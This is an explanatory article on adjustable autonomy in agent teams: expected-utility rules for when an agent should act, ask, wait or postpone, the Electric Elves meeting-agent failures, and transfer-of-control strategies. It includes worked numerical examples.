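# Transfer-of-control strategies in agent teams: planning when to act, ask, wait or delay

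## Adjustable autonomy and the problem these models address

Adjustable autonomy is the ability of a software agent or robot to change, during operation, how much it decides by itself and how much it leaves to someone else. Since about 2001, some artificial intelligence researchers have treated the use of this ability as a planning problem for agents that work in teams with people and cannot count on them to answer quickly.

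Suppose a research group has agreed to meet at 3 pm. Each member has a software agent that keeps the others informed, and shortly before three, one agent has to tell the group whether its user will attend. The agent has only a calendar and a location signal, which places the user somewhere outside the building. The user knows far more, such as whether their errand is nearly over. The agent could ask, but the user may be driving, and the agent can't tell whether an unanswered message is unread or ignored. Meanwhile, the others are waiting in the room. If the agent wrongly announces that the user is coming, they will wait for someone who doesn't arrive, and if it wrongly announces that the user isn't, they may cancel a meeting the user was about to join. The agent can also delay the meeting by fifteen minutes, which gives the user time to answer but slightly disrupts everyone else's afternoon.

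The example comes from Electric Elves, a working system described in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002). Its team of agents handled daily routine for a research group at the University of Southern California. The agents faced four kinds of decision, including what to order for lunch. Decisions about attendance at meetings were the most common and the hardest.

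### From levels of autonomy to single decisions

An early definition of adjustable autonomy came from space engineering. *Adjustable Autonomy for Human-Centered Autonomous Systems on Mars* (Dorais, Bonasso and colleagues, 1998) used the term for a system that can move among many levels of autonomy while it runs, whether a person, another system or the system itself makes the change. The level depended on several things. A rover that can act on the command to find evidence of stratification in a rock has more autonomy than one that needs commands like "go straight 10 meters". It also has more if it runs its scientific instruments as well as its wheels, may override a harmful command, or can work unattended for a year instead of a day.

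A radio signal can take up to 40 minutes to reach Mars and return, so nobody on Earth can steer a rover through a long drive, and a crew on the planet would have little time to spare for it. Yet Dorais and colleagues thought it simpler to build a rover that can call on a human for help than one that handles every situation alone. They wanted human interaction with the system to be as capable as possible and necessary as rarely as possible. A 1997 test at NASA's Johnson Space Center gave some evidence that this could work. Four people lived in a sealed chamber for 91 days, and for 73 of those days software with adjustable autonomy moved oxygen and carbon dioxide between the crew, a plant chamber and an incinerator. In earlier tests, engineers had spent at least 16 hours a day at the life-support workstation. In this one, the gas transfer took six to eight hours of shift work a week, plus a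 few hours for each harvest and each incineration. When the software needed a laboratory result that its sensors could not supply, it asked the engineers.

Scerri and colleagues narrowed this broad notion to something an agent can plan with. They considered who has the right to make each decision, rather than setting one level of autonomy for the whole system. Giving that right to another party, human or agent, is a *transfer of control*. An agent can therefore make decisions about lunch with full autonomy while having handed the decision about the 3 pm meeting to its user.

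They then described any instance of the problem by six elements, written ⟨A, α, ρ, ≍, d, E⟩.

| Symbol | Element | General meaning | In the meeting example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Agent | The agent that must get the decision made | The user's software agent |
| α | Joint activity | What the team is doing together | The attendees meet at the same time |
| ρ | Role | The agent's own part in the joint activity | Ensuring that its user arrives at the scheduled time |
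| ≍ | Coordination constraints | Requirements that link this role to the roles of others | All the attendees arrive simultaneously |
| d | Decision | A choice that the role requires | Whether the user will attend |
| E | Entities | The parties able to make the decision | The user and the agent |

The agent cannot attend the meeting and can only try to make sure that its user does. It has to predict whether the user will attend, but the user can also bring this about by setting off, which is a large part of why the user is the better party to ask. The parties in E need not belong to the team; an agent might turn to an outside expert. The constraints can also take forms other than simultaneous arrival, such as a fixed order of tasks or a limit on their total cost, though Scerri and colleagues dealt mainly with timing.

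The same elements fit a different case from the same office, where the group used auctions to choose who would present at research meetings. The agent is the auctioneer, and the decision is whether to close the bidding now or wait for a better bid. Either the agent or the human team leader can make that decision. The constraint is that the most capable willing person gets the job with enough time left to prepare. Bids might arrive over several days, so the agent has to weigh the chance of a better presenter against the preparation time lost by waiting.

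For a given decision, the agent can take two kinds of action. It can transfer control to any party in E, usually including itself, with no general limit on how often or for how long. It can also make a *coordination change*, which alters the constraints to relieve the pressure on the decision but has drawbacks of its own. Examples include postponing the meeting, reordering tasks and swapping roles. In the auction case, rescheduling the research meeting was possible, but the drawbacks were too great for it to be useful.

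When an agent transfers control of a decision, it does not know when the answer will arrive or how good it will be. If it sent the request by email, it may not know whether the user is even aware of having control. The agent must still choose the actions that maximise the team's expected utility. A user's dislike of interruptions is one of several factors that reduce this utility, and it does not by itself rule out an interruption.

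The definition covers one decision in isolation, a simplification that Scerri and colleagues acknowledged. Real agents face many decisions at once, and passing many of them to the user makes a prompt answer to any of them less likely.

### Expected utility, and planning over time

Utility is a number for how good an outcome is. Expected utility is the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. As an invented example, suppose an agent thinks there is a 70 percent chance that its user will attend. Correctly announcing attendance has a utility of 10, and wrongly announcing it has a utility of −20, because the group then waits in vain. Correctly announcing absence has a utility of 4, since the others can at least start, and wrongly announcing it has a utility of −10. The expected utility of announcing attendance is then 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1, and that of announcing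 absence is 0.3 × 4 − 0.7 × 10 = −5.8. If the agent has to make an announcement now, on its own, it should say that the user is coming, even though it has a 30 percent chance of being wrong.

A user who always answers correctly would produce 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 = 8.2. The user's knowledge is therefore worth 7.2 to the team, so the team should accept a loss of at most 7.2 from waiting and interruption to get an answer that is certain to come.

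The trouble is that it is not certain to come, and whether to go on waiting depends on what the agent could do afterwards. A *Markov decision process*, or MDP, is the standard mathematical model for choices of this sort, which follow one another under uncertainty. It has four ingredients:

- A *state* is a description of the situation at one moment. For the meeting it would include the time, who has control and whether an answer has arrived. It might also record that the group first expected to meet at 3:00, now expects 3:15 after a postponement, and that the agent itself expects its user at 3:30.
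- An *action* is something the agent can do in a state, such as ask, wait, postpone or announce.
- A *transition probability* is the chance that a given action in a given state leads to a particular next state. If the agent asks at 2:55, one possible next state is "3:00, answered" and another is "3:00, no answer".
- A *reward* is the immediate gain or loss that comes with a step, for example the cost of five more minutes with people sitting idle.

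"Markov" means that the probability of what happens next depends only on the current state and action, so the state must include anything from the past that still matters. For example, if a third postponement would upset the group much more than the first, the state must include the number of postponements so far.

The solution of an MDP is a *policy*, a rule that gives an action for every state. One finds it by reasoning back from later states to earlier ones. Keep the utilities above, and suppose that the agent has already asked, that the user has an even chance of answering in any five minutes, and that the group's waiting costs 3 between 3:00 and 3:05, 5 in the five minutes after that, and still more later. At 3:05, with no answer yet, waiting once more is worth −5 + 0.5 × 8.2 + 0.5 × 1 = −0.4. Announcing attendance at once is worth 1, so the agent should announce. Now step back to 3:00.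 Waiting there is worth −3 + 0.5 × 8.2 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.6, which beats 1, so the agent should hold on. The policy for these two states is to wait at three o'clock and speak at five past. (The sum leaves the 70 percent untouched as the minutes go by, which a realistic model would not do.)

An MDP assumes that the agent knows which state it is in, but often the agent can't directly observe, for example, whether the user is at a desk or in a car. A *partially observable* MDP, or POMDP, drops this assumption. The agent instead keeps a *belief*, which is a probability for each possible state, and revises it as evidence comes in. Suppose the agent starts with even odds between desk and car, and that a user answers within five minutes 60 percent of the time at a desk and 10 percent of the time in a car. After five minutes without an answer, the probability that the user is at a desk falls from 50 to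 about 31 percent. A POMDP policy can use this evidence because it gives an action for every belief, whereas an MDP policy gives one for every state. However, a POMDP policy is much harder to compute. Scerri and colleagues used an MDP, with the user's observable location as a proxy for the likely time of arrival.

### Three goals in conflict, and four early rules

The rewards in such a model have to put three goals on one scale. The team wants a good decision, which usually means asking the person who knows best. People want few interruptions. The team also wants to avoid disrupting its coordination, for example by leaving people waiting in a room or rearranging their schedules. According to Scerri and colleagues, earlier research had tried to balance the first two goals, mostly for one agent and one user. The third arises when other people depend on the outcome.

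How disruptive an interruption is depends on what the user is doing. *Attention-Sensitive Alerting* (Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel, 1999) describes software that took this into account for messages on a computer screen. The software used the user's calendar, the sounds in the office, and mouse and keyboard activity to estimate how likely it was that the user was, say, writing with concentration or just browsing. It averaged the disruption from an alert across those possibilities and weighed the result against the loss from delaying the message. For news about a meeting, that loss tends to build up faster before the meeting than after it, when many of the options for action have gone. This is a problem for the agent with the 3 pm meeting, because an answer is worth most in the last few minutes beforehand, when the user may well be hurrying down a corridor and least able to give one.

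No action serves all three goals. Asking improves the decision, but it interrupts the user and holds up the group if the reply is slow. If the agent announces a decision without asking, nobody has to wait, but the decision may be wrong. Postponing the meeting preserves the chance of a good answer but inconveniences the other attendees.

Scerri and colleagues listed four rules that earlier researchers had used to decide when an agent should transfer control. The first, which they took from Horvitz and colleagues, is to transfer control whenever doing so has a higher expected utility than the agent deciding alone. Gunderson and Martin used uncertainty alone, so the agent gives up control whenever its uncertainty is high. The third rule, which Scerri and colleagues attributed to Dorais and colleagues, gives the decision to a person if a mistake by the agent could do serious harm. The fourth,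 from Ferguson, Allen and Miller, is to transfer only the decisions that the agent lacks the capability to make.

These rules can lead to different decisions about the meeting. Under the uncertainty rule, an agent that is only 70 percent sure might well ask, however trivial the meeting. Under the harm rule, it would ask before a large and important meeting but not before a chat between two colleagues. Under the capability rule, it might never ask, since it is able to make an announcement itself. The expected-utility rule is the most general because it includes both doubt, as probabilities, and harm, as utilities. But the calculation can leave out the effect of a late reply, and Scerri and colleagues found that earlier work commonly assumed a prompt decision from anyone the agent asked.

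## The one-shot choice between acting, asking and doing nothing

In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Eric Horvitz worked out the expected-utility rule for a software assistant that serves one person at a computer. The assistant, LookOut, ran alongside Microsoft's email and calendar program, Outlook. Each time the user opened a message, LookOut estimated from the text how likely the user was to want the calendar or a new appointment. It used a text classifier trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar.

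LookOut could then do nothing, ask whether the user wanted help, or fill in an appointment for the user to correct. In one mode, an animated character asked aloud and listened for a reply such as "sure" or "not now". If LookOut chose to act but could not work out the day and time, it opened the calendar at the most likely week and left the rest to the user. The choice was one-shot because the calculation covered only this choice, not anything LookOut might do afterwards.

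### Two thresholds

Let p be the probability that the user wants the service, given the evidence in the message. Horvitz gave each option one utility for the case in which the user wants the service and another for the case in which the user does not, on a scale from zero to one. Take these invented numbers:

| Option | Utility if wanted | Utility if not wanted | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
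| Act | 1 | 0 | p |
| Do nothing | 0.2 | 1 | 1 − 0.8p |
| Ask | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.7 + 0.1p |

Their order follows Horvitz's reasoning. A user who wants an appointment finds a question slightly worse than getting the appointment directly, while a user who doesn't want one finds a question much less annoying than an unwanted window.

Leave asking aside for a moment. When the user does not want the service, acting loses 1 compared with doing nothing. When the user does want it, doing nothing loses 0.8 compared with acting. Acting is therefore better when 0.8p is greater than 1 × (1 − p), and the two options are equal at the threshold

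p* = loss from an unwanted action / (loss from an unwanted action + loss from a missed chance to help) = 1 / 1.8 = 5/9.

When the agent can also ask, it does nothing if p is below 1/3, asks if p is between 1/3 and 7/9, and acts if p is above 7/9. Doing nothing and asking are equally good where 1 − 0.8p = 0.7 + 0.1p, which gives p = 1/3. Asking and acting are equally good where 0.7 + 0.1p = p, which gives p = 7/9. The threshold of 5/9 no longer matters, because there acting and doing nothing are each worth 0.56 and asking is worth 0.76.

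Now suppose that every question lowers utility by a further c, whether or not the user wants the service. The lower threshold becomes (0.3 + c)/0.9 and the upper one (0.7 − c)/0.9, so they move towards each other.

| Extra cost of asking | Do nothing below | Act above | Width of the asking range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.44 |
| 0.1 | 0.44 | 0.67 | 0.22 |
| 0.2 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0 |

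If asking lowers utility by 0.2, the thresholds meet at 5/9, and if it lowers utility by more, the agent should never ask. *Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of assistants that offer help unprompted, extends this result to any number of options. Each option's expected utility is a straight line when plotted against p, and the best option at any p is the one with the highest line. An option whose line is never the highest, such as asking in the second case above, can be ruled out.

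The asking range can also be understood in terms of *expected regret*, the gap between the score the agent can expect from its best action now and the score it could expect if it knew the answer. In the example, an agent that knew what the user wanted would always score 1. At p = 0.9, acting has an expected score of 0.9, so the expected regret is 0.1. Asking loses 0.21 on average, so the agent shouldn't ask. At p = 0.6, the regret is 0.4 and asking loses 0.24, so it should. *Act or Clarify?* (2026), a study of human communication, proposes that expected regret explains when people ask one another clarifying questions, and predicts from this that uncertainty matters most when mistakes have serious consequences.

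Users can also give wrong answers. *CAPTURE* (2026), a paper on personalised assistants, covers a simpler case in which the agent loses 1 for each mistake and κ for each question, and the user's answer is wrong with probability ε. An agent that follows whatever answer it gets should ask exactly when its own chance of error is greater than κ + ε. If κ is 0.1 and 5 percent of answers are wrong, the agent should ask whenever it is less than 85 percent sure.

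The utilities depend on the circumstances. An unwanted window does more harm when the user is deep in another task, which raises the threshold for acting. Plenty of free screen space reduces the harm and lowers the threshold. A user in a hurry loses more if help doesn't come. If the utility of doing nothing for a user who wants help falls from 0.2 to 0 as a result, the agent in the example should start asking at p = 0.27 instead of 0.33. LookOut came with default utilities, but users could enter their own or set the two thresholds directly.

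Even a welcome offer can come too early. Horvitz recorded how long several users spent on a message before they opened the calendar. They spent longer on longer messages, up to a limit, so LookOut delayed its offers to match.

### The price of an interruption

The cost of a question in this example is simply assumed. In their work on email alerts, Horvitz and colleagues calculated one from what the user was probably doing. They also took into account that people check their email without prompting, so an alert only saves the time until the user would have looked anyway. Their rule was to send an alert when its net value is positive:

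net value = (expected loss per minute of delay × minutes until the user would look anyway) − expected cost of the interruption.

Suppose a message has a 20 percent chance of being urgent, and each minute of delay causes a loss of 0.5 if it is urgent and 0.05 if it isn't. The expected loss is then 0.14 a minute. If the user would otherwise look at the inbox in 30 minutes, an alert prevents an expected loss of 4.2. Suppose also that the interruption causes a loss of 10 if the user is concentrating and 1 if the user is browsing, and that there is a 30 percent chance the user is concentrating. The expected loss from interrupting is 3.7, so the alert is just worth sending. If the user would look in 20 minutes, the alert would prevent a loss of only 2.8, and the software should not send it. Combining two such messages in a single alert would prevent a loss of 5.6, which could justify the interruption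 even though a summary of two messages takes longer to read.

Horvitz and colleagues built prototypes, called Priorities, that estimated how urgent each message was. In one test, a team member scored 200 emails for urgency by hand, and the scores had a correlation of 0.9 with the software's estimates. That is a close match, but it comes from a single reader who had helped design the system. The test also covered only the urgency side of the formula, and the team was still developing ways to assess how disruptive an interruption would be.

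One way to estimate the cost of an interruption is to ask people to put a dollar value on it. *Coordinates* describes a system that forecast whether people would be present and available, and let them set different values for different kinds of interruption. If there is a 60 percent chance that someone is in a meeting where an interruption would cost them $15, and the cost is otherwise $2, the expected cost is $9.80. Authorised colleagues could look up this figure before they called. In *BusyBody*, Horvitz, Koch and Apacible described software that learned each user's costs by interrupting them now and then, during a training phase, to ask how interruptible they felt.

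None of these values depends on how often the system has already bothered the user. Robin Cohen, Michael Fleming and Michael Cheng developed a *bother cost* that does. In Cheng's version, a question has a base cost of 5, 10 or 20, depending on its difficulty. The system multiplies this by a factor for how busy the user is, from 0.75 to 1.25, and by another for how unwilling the user is to help, from 0.5 to 2. It then adds a term for earlier questions, each of which loses 10 percent of its weight with every unit of time. As past questions add up, this term grows faster than proportionally for an unwilling user and slower than proportionally for a willing one. The table gives the bother cost of three questions of medium difficulty, asked two time units apart, for a user who is neither relaxed nor busy.

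| User | First question | Second question | Third question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willing | 5 | 9.8 | 12.5 |
| Neutral | 10 | 18.1 | 24.7 |
| Unwilling | 20 | 33.7 | 48.7 |

Cheng only suggested these constants as possible values, so the pattern matters more than the figures. A question worth asking the first time may not be worth asking the third time, even if the agent is just as unsure. *A user modeling approach for reasoning about interaction sensitive to bother* (Cohen, Jung and colleagues, 2011) extends the framework from one agent with one user to many agents, and applies it to hospital emergency rooms.

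*Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) uses a similar idea. The robot asks when its uncertainty about the person's goal exceeds a threshold that represents how disruptive a question would be. The threshold is high just after the robot has asked something, then falls steadily to a minimum. If the robot gives one possible goal a probability of 70 percent and three others 10 percent each, its uncertainty is 68 percent of the maximum, so it waits until the threshold has fallen below that level. The rule doesn't include the harm a wrong guess would do, so it is closer to Gunderson and Martin's uncertainty rule than to Horvitz's rule.

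### Tests with language models

An assistant built on a large language model can seldom express its uncertainty as a single probability, because a request such as "book a flight to London" leaves many details open. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) had the model list the things the user might want and estimate how likely each is. For each possible question, the model predicts the answers the user might give and estimates how each would change those probabilities. The assistant asks the question with the largest expected gain if that gain exceeds a fixed penalty per question, and otherwise it acts.

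They tested this with two 2025 models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The tasks were guessing an animal, diagnosing a disease, choosing a flight and shopping online from an incomplete request. A correct diagnosis was worth ten times as much as a correct animal guess. The alternatives included asking a fixed number of questions and asking until the model's confidence passed a threshold. The method matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, although it needed no tuning and the researchers had tuned the alternatives by hand. Its largest advantage, 1.36 points of utility, came when questions carried a high penalty. A confidence threshold ignores the stakes, so one that suits guessing animals will not generally suit diagnosing diseases.

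The method still needs someone to set the penalty for asking a question. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) addresses the problem that this penalty varies between users and isn't known in advance. It measures the attention an assistant takes up by counting its questions, adding extra for those that are of little use or hard to read. It then reports how much reward a unit of attention must be worth for two assistants to be equally good. If one earns a reward of 0.80 for four units of attention and another earns 0.74 for one unit, the break-even value is (0.80 − 0.74)/(4 − 1) = 0.02 per unit. Anyone who values their attention more highly than that should prefer the assistant that asks less.

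The other half of the calculation, the probability, has turned out to be just as delicate. Fu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, studied when an assistant should offer help that nobody has requested. Theirs makes an offer when the probability that the user will accept is at least

cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + probability that help is needed × cost of missed help).

When help is certainly needed, this threshold equals Horvitz's p*. With the losses of 1 and 0.8 from the example above, it is 0.56 when the need is certain and 0.71 when the probability of need is 0.5. On 233 recorded sequences of people coding, writing and going about daily tasks, the assistant made 99 percent of the offers it should have made. Of all its offers, 23 percent were false alarms, compared with about 50 percent for two earlier models trained to be proactive. A panel of three language models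 judged which offers were welcome, but human experts who judged the same assistant found a similar false-alarm rate of 26 percent.

Not all of this improvement came from the formula, since Fu and colleagues also trained the model on selected examples. When they tested thresholds without the rest of the system, a flat threshold of 0.5 did best. It scored 81 percent on F1, a measure that combines missed offers and false alarms, against 70 percent for a threshold that varied with need and 47 percent for one based on costs alone. A threshold derived from costs works well only if the probability compared with it is accurate, and they attributed the result to poorly calibrated estimates of need. Events the model called 70 percent likely did not happen 70 percent of the time.

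Tang and colleagues pointed out that, even when the probabilities are right, comparing immediate outcomes leaves out the value of staying silent so that the agent can keep watching and step in later. The quality of the help also matters, because two suggestions can be equally likely to meet a need, yet only one may be good enough to justify an interruption.

### Adding the cost of waiting

Horvitz's calculation assumes that there is one user, that the user answers promptly, and that no teammates are waiting for the result. None of the utilities depends on when the answer comes. But if the user did not answer, LookOut's character waited, for longer if p was high or the user said "hmmm", then made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. Silence therefore had the same result as doing nothing, which was a small loss when only an entry in the user's own calendar was at stake.

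To account for users who might not answer, Fleming and Cohen multiplied the gain from an answer by the probability of getting one, then subtracted a penalty for the time the exchange would take. For the 3 pm meeting, asking was worth 7.2 if the user was certain to answer, so it would be worth 3.6 with a user who answers half the time, before subtracting the penalty. The calculation still covered only one question to one user.

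Scerri and colleagues reformulated LookOut's choice for teams. They treated acting and doing nothing as decisions the agent makes alone, and asking as a transfer of control to the user. With no wait cost, their model selected the same options as Horvitz's. The best option changed when they kept p fixed but made the wait cost grow faster. They concluded that Horvitz's approach would need modification wherever wait costs are not negligible, as in many teams.

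In the earlier example, at p = 0.6, asking is worth 0.76 and acting is worth 0.6. If the user takes five minutes to reply and the team loses 0.02 for each minute of waiting, asking is worth 0.66 and is still the best option. If the team loses 0.04 a minute, asking is worth 0.56, so the agent should act without asking, even though it is no surer of what the user wants. If the agent knows how long the reply will take, it can add the loss from waiting to c, which narrows the asking range as shown above. Usually it doesn't know, and the loss keeps growing until the user replies.

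The simpler model's premises often hold for its intended user. LookOut's user was at a desk, had just opened the message and could answer with one word, and nobody else was waiting. Scerri and colleagues themselves described Horvitz's theory as one for a user at a workstation. Someone who has just typed a request to a chatbot is in much the same position, and recent work often keeps the same premises. Tang and colleagues stated their formula for a question's value in the special case where the answer is immediate, and the penalty Dong and colleagues assign to a question does not depend on how long the user takes to reply. The premises are harder to defend when someone gives an agent a long task and leaves it to work alone. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), which is about such agents, counts both delay and interruption as drawbacks of asking partway through.

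## Why a single rigid transfer failed in a team

The researchers who built Electric Elves decided against one-shot transfers of control after using them in their own work. The system ran day and night at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute from June 2000. *Electric Elves* (Chalupsky, Gil and colleagues, 2002) describes about 15 agents, including nine personal assistants that each served one person. Each assistant tracked its user's location using a calendar, computer activity, infrared signals inside the building and a GPS receiver outside it. If the user seemed likely to miss a meeting, the assistant sent a message asking whether to cancel it, delay it or let the others go ahead.

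### Two decision trees

The first design borrowed from CAP, an earlier, successful assistant for scheduling meetings, which learned its user's preferences from past choices. Like CAP, it used C4.5, a standard program that uses examples to build a *decision tree*, a branching series of questions with an answer at the end of each branch. In an invented example, one branch might delay a meeting by fifteen minutes if the user is outside the building, the meeting starts in less than ten minutes and fewer than four people are attending.

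In *Don't Cancel My Barcelona Trip*, Scerri, Tambe and colleagues (2000) gave each agent two decision trees. One predicted the action to take, and the other determined whether to take it without asking. They trained the first on eleven attributes of the situation, such as the user's seniority and the number of people attending. The second used twelve, including the action the first tree predicted. To collect examples, the agent proposed an action in a dialogue box. The user chose their preferred action and used a check-box to indicate whether the agent should ask for confirmation in similar situations.

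Early tests went fairly well. In a two-week trial with five people, one user's agent stopped choosing wrong actions after ten meetings, and the user let it decide everything alone. Another user's agent kept making errors, apparently because the user handled each meeting differently, and the user let it decide nothing. In *Adaptive Agent Integration Architectures for Heterogeneous Team Members*, Tambe, Pynadath and colleagues tested how well an agent could predict which decisions its user would delegate. They used records of 58 real meetings. In each of five runs, they trained the tree on 36 records chosen at random and tested it on the other 22. Accuracy usually rose, reaching as much as 91 percent, or 20 of 22 predictions.

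Both tests compared an agent's choice with the user's, so they covered only cases in which the user had supplied one. They could not have revealed the problem that came next.

### From endless waiting to a five-minute limit

When the second tree called for asking the user, the agent asked and then waited indefinitely for a reply. Colleagues waited in the meeting room for word from the missing person's agent, which could not update them because its user had not replied. According to Chalupsky and colleagues, users kept certain decisions for themselves but were sometimes unavailable to make them. The second tree predicted which decisions a user wanted to make, but not whether the user would be free to make them.

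The researchers therefore added a time-out. If the user did not reply within five minutes, the agent took the action that the first tree recommended. Scerri and colleagues found that this improved performance, but the system made some serious errors once it was in continuous use, and they described four of them.

First, Milind Tambe's agent wrongly cancelled a meeting with the director of the division, because C4.5 had generalised too far from its training examples. *Electric Elves*, a short 2000 paper by Pynadath, Tambe and colleagues with the same main title as the later one, suggested that such mistakes got through because C4.5 ignored how much harm each kind of error would do. Suppose that in ten similar situations the user cancelled six times and delayed four times. A tree built to be right as often as possible will cancel. But if a wrong cancellation loses the team 20 points and a wrong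 delay loses it 2, the expected loss is 0.4 × 20 = 8 from cancelling and only 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 from delaying.

Then David Pynadath's agent wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting. The time-out had forced the agent to make a decision it was not equipped to make. Postponing the meeting would have done less harm and given Pynadath longer to answer, but the design gave the agent no way to compare postponing with cancelling.

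A third agent delayed one meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time, for a total of about four hours. It was correctly applying a learned rule, but the rule dealt with one decision at a time and did not account for the nuisance to everyone else. The agent therefore could not work out that one long delay would have been better than dozens of short ones.

Finally, Tambe's agent volunteered him for a presentation he did not want to give. C4.5 had learned a wrong rule from a few examples. Chalupsky and colleagues explained that the agent did ask him first, but followed the rule when the time-out expired. People took about two days on average to decide whether they wanted to present. If the five-minute limit applied to this decision too, the agent would almost certainly end up making it for them.

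These incidents show that the design could fail in each of these ways, but not how often it did. The researchers both built and used the system. USC Viterbi's *The Hardest Working Elves in Cyberspace* (2001) described Tambe's group as using themselves as guinea pigs. Tambe and Pynadath co-wrote the account of the failures, and their own agents made three of the four errors. The researchers were therefore well placed to know what had happened and why, but they also chose which incidents to report and did not say how many decisions the trees got right. In 2000, Pynadath and colleagues mentioned only "one or two instances" of wrongly cancelled meetings. They also described agents that had correctly delayed meetings for users who were still driving to work and could not reply.

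### The argument against committing to one party

Scerri and colleagues used these failures to support a general argument, which has three premises:

- The user may not answer in time.
- Other people depend on the answer and lose something while they wait.
- The agent's own decision may be wrong, and the mistake may be expensive.

If all three are true, it is risky to commit to either party, because an agent may leave its team stranded by asking and waiting, or make a serious mistake by deciding alone. A fixed time-out doesn't remove the risk, because after five minutes it leaves the decision to the agent, however poor its information and however much is at stake.

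The claim that users may not answer in time is well supported. The researchers estimated that a user took five minutes on average to answer a dialogue box on a workstation and an hour to answer a message on a handheld computer. They assumed that, for a given decision, a user who has not yet answered is equally likely to answer in any minute. If so, 63 percent of users at a workstation would answer within five minutes, but only 8 percent of those with a handheld. For the decision about presenting, which took users two days on average, fewer than one in 500 would answer within five minutes. The averages are rough, but they differ so much that the roughness hardly matters.

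Whether other people lose by waiting depends on the decision. Delays over meetings clearly did harm, because colleagues sat in a room waiting for an answer. The loss is greater for a large meeting and grows quickly once people have arrived. But in the auction for a presenter, one more day of waiting does little harm.

The quality of the agent's decisions also varied. Scerri and colleagues estimated that the user and the agent would decide about equally well in some cases, while in others the user's decision would be worth about ten times as much. In the two-week trial, the first user's agent had stopped making errors, so it was reasonable to let it act alone. That user had already let the agent decide everything, so a time-out would have made no difference. It would have mattered to the second user, who had kept every decision because the agent was unreliable. A time-out affects only the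 decisions that users keep. If people tend to keep the decisions their agents get wrong, a time-out gives the agent control where it is least fit to have it. Two users are too few to establish this tendency, though it would be sensible behavior.

The argument against rigid transfers does not account for all four errors. Scerri and colleagues mentioned a time-out only in connection with the cancelled research meeting and the unwanted presentation. They attributed the director's meeting and the 50 delays to over-generalisation and a failure to plan ahead, and an agent that never transferred control could make both mistakes. Those two errors are therefore evidence that an agent should weigh the consequences of errors and think several steps ahead. The evidence against rigid transfers is the cancelled research meeting, the unwanted presentation and the endless waiting that came before them.

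### Would more data or a better time-out have been enough?

The trees may have needed more examples. Scerri and colleagues accepted that C4.5 might in theory have learned rules that balanced the costs, allowed for uncertainty and covered the special cases, but they thought this would take a very large amount of training data. The early tests support this view. The first user in the two-week trial produced 20 examples, or about ten a week. At that rate, a kind of meeting that makes up one percent of a user's calendar would appear about once every ten weeks, and the agent would need to see it several times to learn much. Meetings with the division director may well have been about that rare.

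More examples might not have helped with ordinary meetings either. Tambe and colleagues found that accuracy did not improve with more than 36 examples. For meetings of middling importance, people's answers about what they would delegate sometimes seemed inconsistent. Either the users were inconsistent, or their answers depended on something the attributes left out. More examples with the same attributes would not supply the missing information, and if the users were inconsistent, they would show only which answer each user gave more often.

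A tree can also be trained to treat some errors as worse than others, which would directly address the weakness that Pynadath and colleagues suspected. An agent with such a tree might well have left the director's meeting in place. But it would still have treated each five-minute delay as a new decision, unless the attributes included the number of earlier delays. It would also have been no better at handling a user's failure to reply.

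The other obvious fix is to choose a better time limit. Under the same assumption about replies, we can calculate how long an agent would have to wait for a 90 percent chance of an answer.

| Decision and channel | Average time to reply | Chance of a reply within five minutes | Wait needed for a 90 percent chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attendance, workstation | 5 minutes | 63 percent | 12 minutes |
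| Attendance, handheld computer | 1 hour | 8 percent | 2 hours 18 minutes |
| Whether to present | 2 days | 0.2 percent | 4.6 days |

No single time limit suits all three. A limit long enough for the handheld would keep a room full of people waiting for more than two hours, while one short enough for the room would pass most of the handheld decisions to the agent. Scerri and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by calculating expected utilities. They found that a fixed limit does well when the user and the agent decide about equally well, but very badly when the user decides much better than the agent.

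A designer could set a different time limit for each location and type of meeting, but would still have to decide what the agent does when the time runs out. Always postponing the meeting by five minutes and asking again would have saved the weekly research meeting, but it could also cause another run of 50 delays if the user stayed out of reach. If the rule instead depends on how often the agent has already postponed, where the user is now and how long people have been waiting, it becomes a plan with several steps, which the researchers went on to build.

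Scerri and colleagues conceded that if the user's availability and the harm done by waiting change little from one decision to the next, the same way of transferring control may always be right, and C4.5 might learn it from a small amount of data. This might be true of a control room where an operator is always on duty and the alarms are all about equally urgent. In Electric Elves, both conditions varied. Users moved between their desks and the road, and the events their agents might have to reschedule ranged from an informal chat with a colleague to a lecture in a full room.

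## Strategies, their expected utility and the best time to take control back

Scerri and colleagues replaced the five-minute limit with a *transfer-of-control strategy*, a planned, conditional sequence of transfers of control and coordination changes. The agent follows the sequence until the party in control makes the decision. For example, it might plan to ask its user, wait up to eight minutes and then decide for itself. If the user answers in the third minute, the agent drops the rest of the plan.

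A strategy is written as a string of letters. H means the human has control, A means the agent decides, and D means the agent makes a coordination change, such as postponing the meeting. A number in brackets is the longest time a party keeps control.

| Strategy | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| A | Decides at once |
| H | Asks the user and waits for as long as it takes |
| HA | Asks, waits until the best moment to stop, then decides |
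| H(5)A | Asks, waits up to five minutes, then decides |
| HDHA | Asks, waits, postpones the meeting, goes on waiting, then decides |

A strategy written without numbers uses the best possible timing, so HA can never be worse than H(5)A. The notation can also include more people, as in Bob(5)Ed(10)A, where the agent gives Bob five minutes, then Ed ten, then decides alone.

The agent's turn to decide, A, usually comes last because the agent can decide instantly. One exception is the strategy ADAH, in which an agent whose processor may be busy with more urgent work tries to decide, postpones the deadline, tries again and finally turns to the user. Any sequence that begins with a transfer counts as a strategy. With two parties and one kind of coordination change, there are 54 possible orders of four steps, not counting differences in timing. Scerri and colleagues left out strategies that ask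 several people at once, which they did not need in Electric Elves.

H(5)A follows the same steps as the old time-out, but the agent arrives at it differently. The time-out applied the same limit and fallback whenever the agent asked its user. For each decision, an agent that plans strategies works out whether to ask, whom to ask, how long to wait and what to do if nobody answers.

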